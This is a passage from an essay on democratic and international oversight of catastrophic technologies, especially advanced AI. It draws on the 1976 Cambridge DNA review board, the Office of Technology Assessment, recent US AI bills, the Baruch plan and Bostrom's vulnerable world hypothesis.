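Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree, though their evidence is indirect. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp say researchers still need to find out what the wider population wants.

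These values affect the advice that governments receive. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord names AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. Cremer and Kemp criticize him for recommending research on how to build aligned AI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. People who don't think humanity has to reach technological maturity have less reason to accept the risk of building it. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. This would remove some of the disagreement, but people who agree about the odds of a disaster may still disagree about how many new medicines to give up for safety.

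Advocates of democratic control argue that the future of the species concerns everyone, that diverse groups reason better than uniform ones, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that might kill them. They also see extreme measures taken in the name of safety as a risk, and expect voters to block them.

The argument about diversity relies partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to get stuck in the same place. But their model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and can recognise a better answer. People who argue about superintelligence often disagree about the goal, and nobody can check the answers in advance.

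Majority voting has a similar weakness. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the danger is unfamiliar, that falls to about 2%.

Critics of popular control argue that experts can see dangers voters overlook. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when no citizens' assembly would have considered discussing atomic bombs. Voters can also worry too much, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. But the experts who know a technology best often work for the people building it. A sensible compromise would be for experts to describe the dangers and citizens to decide which are worth accepting. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something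 close to this in 1976, when it set up a citizen panel to review the risks of recombinant DNA research.

### The Cambridge review of DNA research

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, often inside bacteria. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funds medical research, issued safety guidelines for this work that ranked laboratories by containment, from P1 (the least) to P4 (the most). According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), Harvard University had already planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The university announced a public meeting about the building in a newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA.

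Several Harvard biologists objected, and a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he asks Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", apparently meaning their abbreviations. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium.

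The city manager, James Sullivan, then chose a review board of residents. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had decided against a mixture of supporters and opponents, because each side would try to win over the neutral members, and against a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones in dispute and few had an open mind. The residents he picked included a nurse, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and a former mayor. Scheffler also lists Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist aligned with the left-wing scientists who had helped to raise the alarm.

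The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for reports and building plans. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. The most important was that P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory.

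Scientists on both sides praised the board, as Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually*. George Wald, who opposed the research, admired its "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought the precautions would have been enough even for P4 experiments.

In February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and unanimously adopted the board's main recommendations. The new ordinance banned P4 research and created a five-member committee to oversee the rest. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge also went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring safety training for workers and seats for technicians on the universities' own review committees.

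Some scientists thought the rules were a serious handicap. The Nobel Prize winner David Baltimore complained that Cambridge forbade experiments the NIH allowed. But Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance, the strictest in the country, helped anchor the biotechnology industry in the city. When Biogen was looking for a site in 1980, it chose Cambridge partly because the political fight there was over. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, 200 worried residents came to a meeting about another company's plans, and that company went elsewhere. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own regulations.

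The rules nearly disappeared through neglect. Scheffler found that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978 and that nobody noticed until Biogen wrote to ask about it. By then the oversight committee had lost so many members that it could barely function. Biogen helped the city revise the rules, and the council passed a new version in 1981.

The review is good evidence that ordinary people can understand a technical dispute and reach a decision that both sides respect, but weaker evidence that their decision made anyone safer. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research anywhere, so the NIH guidelines would probably have been enough. The Harvard geneticist George Church told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored bioterrorism. The scientists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the research had also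 left biological weapons off their agenda.

Cambridge also had advantages that a panel on AI would lack. The council had already halted the riskiest work, so the scientists needed the board's approval. The danger came from a building inside the city, where the council had legal power over public health. Even so, Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes councillor Barbara Ackermann warning that scientists would otherwise do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. If a city turned away an AI data centre, the company could train the same model in another state.

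### Citizens' panels on AI

The panels that have discussed AI so far could only give advice. In November 2023, during Britain's AI safety summit, eleven people chosen by lottery spent several days following public events about AI. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, sixty randomly chosen Belgians met over three weekends. They wanted AI to serve people and remain under human control.

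In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the results. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own rules. The participants affected a real system, but Anthropic chose the question and could have ignored the results.

Governments ignore panels too. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–2020 climate assembly "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. Cremer and Kemp point out that people often become more concerned and readier to act after studying a subject together. An assembly can therefore help a government win support for a strict law, but it does little to persuade a government that doesn't want one.

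### The Office of Technology Assessment

Legislators can stop a project, but most of them are not scientists. In 1972 the United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise them. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed it. Its staff worked with outside experts and set out the likely effects of several policies instead of recommending one. In 1993 it estimated that an aircraft spraying 100 kilograms of anthrax spores over Washington on a calm, clear night could kill between one and three million people.

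Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after it had produced about 750 publications. The Republicans had just won control of both houses and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. The OTA cost only about $22 million a year, but it had few defenders. Its reports often took more than a year and sometimes arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. Critics also said universities and other agencies could do the same work. Some conservatives considered it biased, partly because it had doubted President Reagan's missile defence plan, warning in 1988 that the system's software might fail catastrophically the first time it was needed.

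An advisory office therefore needs protection from politicians who dislike its findings, but in the United States those politicians control its budget. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, expanded its technology team in 2019. But a report that takes a year to write would be a poor guide to AI models that companies replace every few months.

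### Early-warning signs

Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggested a way to prepare decisions in advance in their 2021 paper *Artificial Canaries*. Coal miners once took canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds first. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted similar warnings of major changes in AI. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a development that would greatly affect society, such as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.
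2. Ask experts which milestones AI would probably have to pass first.
3. Have the experts draw a diagram together, with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it makes possible.
4. Watch the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, because reaching one of them could bring rapid progress on many others.

Suppose the worry is AI that can do AI research without people. Experts might think that a system able to notice its own mistakes would be better at planning experiments, writing long programs and checking results. This ability would then be a good canary, or early warning sign. A legislature could decide in advance that once a model passes an agreed test of it, a citizens' assembly must meet and developers must delay larger training runs. Cremer and Whittlestone hoped such warnings would give the public time to influence a technology before it was widely used.

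The method makes good use of both groups, since experts identify the signs and the public decides how to respond. It fails if the experts draw the wrong diagram, and AI has often surprised them, for example when chatbots could write passable essays before robots could reliably fold laundry. Companies may also train a model to fail the test, or not report the result. The warning must also come early enough for the public to decide. The Cambridge board took about five months from its appointment to its verdict, which would be too slow if AI advances as fast as OpenAI's chief scientist expects.

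### State laws and federal bills

American states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

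These laws help outsiders see what a company is doing, and a company that has to publish a plan may write a better one. But the laws still let the company decide whether to release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would change that, though none of them is law.

| Law or proposal | Main requirements | Who can stop a dangerous model |
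|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety plans, faster incident reports | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards | The federal government |
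| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluations and government approval before release | The federal government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, liability for harm to third parties | The secretary of commerce |

The proposals also differ in when the government can act. MONITOR requires approval before release, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. A coalition of campaign groups complained of such incidents in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026). SAFE AI would have evaluators test models before companies use them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.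 The secretary of commerce's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately.

None of these measures clearly covers military systems. Hashim and colleagues describe duties for companies and a regulator in the Commerce Department. Such a regulator might test a model before a company sold it to the army, but would probably need separate legal authority to test a version that the army had retrained on secret data. States can't regulate the armed forces, though they have some power over contractors. In the 1980s, for example, Cambridge banned the storage of toxic chemicals that a local company was studying for the Pentagon. Scheffler recounts that the company sued, but the state's highest court upheld the ban.

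Congress has been slow. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Cambridge, by comparison, went from a newspaper story to an ordinance in only eight months. But opinion in Congress has shifted. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*), whereas none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. In October, the Republican chair of an important House committee said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

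### What voters want and what companies spend

Hibbard wanted a broad public movement to force politicians to act, and surveys suggest that he would find plenty of support. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would welcome a safe superintelligence, and very few people would say in a survey that something should be built before it is safe.

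In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. In December 2026 Hashim and colleagues reported a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. These results show a clear preference for caution, but not how many people would change their vote over it or would accept a slowdown if they thought China would take the lead.

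Companies can put far more effort into influencing a law than most voters do. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in the 2028 election to be far higher.

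Companies also draft bills for legislators. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Legislators need technical help, and they have had fewer places to get it since the OTA closed.

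### Do democracies choose safety?

The atomic bomb is the most serious counterexample. The United States, a democracy, built the first nuclear weapons and is the only country to have used them in war. Defenders of democratic control can reply that voters had no part in the decision, since the government hid the project from the public and most of Congress. Cremer and Kemp add that nuclear weapons made the country less democratic, because the president alone can order their use.

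But voters would probably have approved of bombing Japanese cities, which 85% of Americans supported in a Gallup poll taken in August 1945. Cremer and Kemp cite surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons, but support depends on the situation described. In a survey experiment published in 2017 by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60% of American respondents said they would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it ended an imaginary war with Iran and saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. Voters may therefore be a poor safeguard against policies that endanger foreigners, even if they are a good one against policies that endanger themselves.

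Democracy's broader record is better. Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines, and say that they make war less likely. The evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that democracies rarely fight one another. But voters can see famine and war, while a catastrophe from superintelligence might come without a smaller disaster to warn them.

Elections also encourage politicians to neglect distant dangers. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a president who serves four years has a 92% chance of leaving office before it happens, but the chance that it will happen within 50 years is 64%. Precautions cost money now, and the politician who funds them will probably get no credit.

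Voters give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparation, even though each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

A legislature can partly correct for this by setting up a regulator whose head serves a long fixed term and must act when an agreed warning sign appears. Many countries protect their central banks in a similar way, so that governments can't cut interest rates just before an election. But this protection would also make it harder for voters to remove the regulator if it was too lenient with companies or stopped something most people wanted.

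## A world authority, and the danger that the remedy does harm

A national regulator has no power over laboratories abroad. A treaty can cover many countries, but each state decides whether to join and whether to stay. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, and the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues could fail if even one outsider built a superintelligence. Some people therefore want a world authority that could stop a dangerous project anywhere, even without the local government's consent. Such an authority would have to be strong enough to overrule the most powerful states, so it could also do terrible harm.

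### One owner for atomic energy

In January 1946 the American secretary of state asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer. In March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

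The consultants rejected the obvious plan, a ban on atomic bombs verified by inspectors. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons* quotes their view that a treaty relying on inspection alone offered "no prospect for security against atomic warfare". Enrichment plants can serve civilian or military purposes, so inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to guess how the country intended to use it.

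The consultants proposed that the United Nations set up an Atomic Development Authority to own the dangerous facilities itself. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the Authority would run every uranium mine, refinery and plant that made bomb material, and carry out research on peaceful and military uses. Countries could still have power stations, under licence and inspection. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb.

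Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The Authority's research would keep its staff expert enough to spot a disguised weapons project. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could seize plants on theirs.

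Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift and certain punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb or running a dangerous plant without a licence. He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in atomic matters. He warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the system of control was working.

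### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would stay. His plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

The order of steps in Baruch's plan was just as hard for the Soviet Union to accept. It would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process early on after giving up very little.

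In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could still block the proposals in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers to explain his position. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. His foreign minister denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In autumn 1946 a Soviet scientist warned that his country seemed to oppose any kind of control, and Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspections, but under the Security Council. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

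Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find more than enough causes for its failure, and think that by the middle of 1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. They also doubt that the veto mattered much, since the only real penalty for a great power was the threat of war. Any world authority would face the same difficulty. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

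When the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, its official policy was to hand them over, on conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening new technology can make radical proposals politically possible. They expect AI to be harder to put under international control, because private companies develop it and it already has great economic value. A country that is sure it can retaliate also gains little from more bombs, whereas there is no obvious point at which making AI more capable stops being useful.

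### Bostrom's urn

Baruch's authority would have controlled one technology that already existed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what it would take to survive dangerous technologies that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has spared humanity a black one.

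His main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could confiscate all the glass and metal, and a few people would be angry, deluded or curious enough to destroy a city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

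- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

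| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each do a little harm, which adds up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
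| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever goes first, if nobody reckless follows |

Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in type 2a, since a developer might launch an unsafe system to avoid losing to someone more reckless.

Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds them incomplete. Giving up all new technology would be a catastrophe in itself. Developing defences faster than weapons would allow more time, but some weapons may have no defence. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help only modestly, because nobody knows how many it would take to do so. If the number needed is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of would-be destroyers changes the outcome in only about 8% of cases. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% or 10%.

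He concludes that only very effective policing and strong global governance together would protect the world against most black balls. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and refers anything suspicious to human officers, who can send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

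Cheap cameras would not solve the problem of false alarms. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Officers could clear many of them with a question, but they would be under great pressure never to miss a plotter.

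### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

Bostrom gives no verdict on whether the world should build strong policing and global governance, but some critics treat his argument as a plan. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, write that he advocates extensive exceptional measures, a reading they attribute to Cremer and Kemp. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. If it is true, the world needs strong policing and global governance to be generally safe. He says this gives a "pro tanto" reason for them, meaning one that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He says almost nothing about how to weigh the drawbacks.

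The critics have some grounds for concern. Bostrom points out that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so a surveillance system would have to be in place beforehand. He suggests that states could in theory build one and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", but says the extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. Under his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose safety measures on everyone else could take the place of a world authority. The first steps he suggests are much milder, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

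Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes Bostrom's idea seriously but proposes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to find a technology that makes humanity's destruction nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Experience can't easily settle which hypothesis is true. Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Once its scientists understand enough chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark can set the whole surface alight.

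Nielsen also observes that vulnerability depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a virus can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it, so vaccines could remove some dangers without surveillance. He hopes to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society by making safety profitable, for example through a tax on dangerous AI.

### Carrico's world federation

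The technoprogressive writer Dale Carrico starts from a fear much like Bostrom's. He thinks violence is inevitable and that discontented people now have tools of unprecedented destructive power. Carrico wants a democratic world federation to contain the violence through legitimate government and to reduce the discontent behind it. He argues that charities and campaign groups cannot do this because they do not represent people democratically, and that states cannot because problems such as weapons proliferation cross their borders. Progressive taxes would fund the federation, and people everywhere would get a basic income, health care and education.

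Bostrom's argument requires only an institution that can prevent disasters, whether or not anyone has voted for it. Carrico's institution needs people's consent, and he expects fair treatment to make them safer. This is plausible for riots, civil wars and some terrorism. Fair treatment would do much less about a type 1 danger, because a few people whom no basic income could satisfy might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

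Representation would be hard to arrange. If the federation gave out seats by population, India and China would hold about a third of them, and a dictatorship would presumably choose its own delegates. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu would count as much as India. The rich countries that own most of the world's nuclear weapons and large data centres would pay the most tax and could easily be outvoted, so they have little reason to join.

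A world parliament would also be slow. To allow faster action, it could let an elected executive close a suspicious laboratory at once, provided that the parliament confirmed the order within two weeks. This would work for closing a laboratory, which can reopen if the order was wrong, but not for actions that cannot be reversed, such as bombing a data centre.

Bostrom's version could act faster, but it would be hard to hold to account. If a single superpower imposed the rules, most of the people living under them would have no vote. Bostrom himself worries that a global institution would be so remote from ordinary people that it might drift from the public interest.

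### How fear of catastrophe can do harm

Response risk is the risk that measures taken against a catastrophe cause serious harm themselves. Cremer and Kemp argue that fear of catastrophe gives governments an excuse to take emergency powers, a habit Kemp calls the "stomp reflex". After an arsonist burned the German parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties by a decree that lasted until 1945. Egypt was under emergency law almost continuously from 1967 to 2012. Governments sometimes give up such powers, as most democracies did when they lifted their COVID-19 lockdowns. But people could see when the pandemic had eased, whereas the danger of human extinction may never clearly pass.

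Hobson and Corry make a related argument about the language of security, in response to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed "existential security" as a framework for protecting humanity's survival. In national politics, leaders who call something a threat to survival can justify measures that people would normally reject. Threats are usually specific and close, such as an army at the border, but a risk is only a possibility, so a government that treats every risk as a threat can always find a reason for further measures. Hobson and Corry also think that a small security elite from already powerful countries might claim to speak for humanity and present its own interests as everyone's.

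They give no example of a government that has seized power to prevent extinction, so they base their warning on how states have behaved in other emergencies. The warning applies more to secret or forcible measures than to a treaty that governments negotiate in public.

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the American law professor Lerner (2018) argues that a world authority would often be bad at preventing catastrophes, even if it never abused its power. He doubts that states would agree to one, because their interests differ. For example, some warming might help Russian farmers, and countries that lead in AI expect to profit from it. He also thought that AI experiments were too cheap for anyone to police, but that objection, like Hughes's similar one, no longer applies to the strongest models.

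Lerner also fears groupthink. A single institution may focus on the wrong danger or choose the wrong solution, and its staff will learn not to disagree. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Lerner thinks the same people would do considerably worse in one large group.

The same arithmetic counts against his argument. If ten independent laboratories each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is also 65%. Variety helps in the search for a vaccine because only one team needs to succeed, but it makes dangerous experiments riskier because a single failure can cause a disaster. It would make sense to have many teams working on defences and a common rule about which experiments nobody may do.

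Lerner's other main argument is that voters can remove a national government, but it is unclear who could remove the officials of a global one. He cites the Manhattan Project to show what an accountable national government can achieve, which is a poor example because the War Department hid the project from nearly all of Congress. His general point is still strong, since even a badly informed legislature can cut off funding once it learns what is going on.

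The worst outcome would be a tyranny that never ended, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Past dictatorships have lost wars, copied freer neighbours or collapsed when a leader died. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government would have no neighbours to lose to or learn from, and that better surveillance could help it prevent rebellion.

A world authority could therefore increase the total danger. Suppose it cut the risk of extinction this century from 10% to 2% but brought a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. The combined risk would fall from 10% to about 7%. But if the risk of extinction started at 4% and the authority cut it to 1%, the same risk of tyranny would raise the combined risk to about 6%. Nobody knows the real figures, which is a good reason to try less drastic measures first.

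### How well safeguards would work

One safeguard is a narrow mandate. Baruch wanted to remove the veto only in atomic matters, and Bostrom's argument supports policing only acts that nearly everyone condemns. Officials who may inspect only uranium plants would find it hard to control the press. AI is harder to separate from the rest of life, because inspectors with access to the largest systems might be able to read millions of people's private conversations. Officials also tend to stretch their mandates. In 2001 the United States Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and later presidents used that authorisation against groups that had played no part in the attacks.

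Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider the powers they have granted. In 2001 Congress gave investigators wider powers to collect business records, with an expiry date at the end of 2005. It renewed them several times before letting them lapse in 2020. The expiry date eventually worked, but it took more than 18 years. Expiry also ends only the legal permission, so if the world authority has put cameras in every home, a future dictator can turn them back on.

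Bostrom suggests dividing control of a surveillance system, so that it works only if several independent parties agree. Suppose there are five keyholders. Each has a 20% chance of approving an abuse and a 90% chance of approving a justified request in a real emergency:

| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified request goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |
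| Any three | 6% | 99% |

Baruch opposed the veto because it would let one member block action in an emergency, but it also makes abuse very unlikely. A majority rule is a reasonable compromise for small decisions, but even a 6% chance of abuse is too high for a system that could make a tyranny permanent. The figures also hold only if the keyholders decide independently, which they won't if one country can bribe or threaten the rest.

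Judicial review helps when people know what the government is doing to them. From 2006 a secret American court repeatedly approved the mass collection of telephone records, usually after hearing only the government's side. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and two years later an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it. A world authority would need courts that hear both sides and a rule requiring it to eventually tell people it has watched them.

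All these safeguards work only if somebody can make the authority obey. States could keep their own armies and lend them to the authority only when they approved of an operation. That would protect strongly against tyranny and still let the authority act against a small country. But the authority could not force the United States or China to close a project, which is the main thing treaties already fail to do. An authority that could force them would be very hard for anyone else to stop.

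### The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

Nothing like Baruch's authority exists for AI. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two much weaker bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The General Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

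The panel's main task is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year. It may describe policies but not recommend them. The dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers. The General Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. For 2026 the Assembly asked the two bodies for little more than a report on the evidence and a summary of the discussion. Neither body can inspect data centres, make binding rules or punish anyone, and neither may address military AI.

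This gives them almost no opportunity to become tyrannical, but also no means of stopping a dangerous project. The American government opposes going further. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under central control.

A panel without power can still help governments agree on the facts. The United Nations climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments relied on it when they negotiated the climate convention of 1992. But they took another 23 years to reach the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target. Many AI researchers expect superintelligence in much less time than that.
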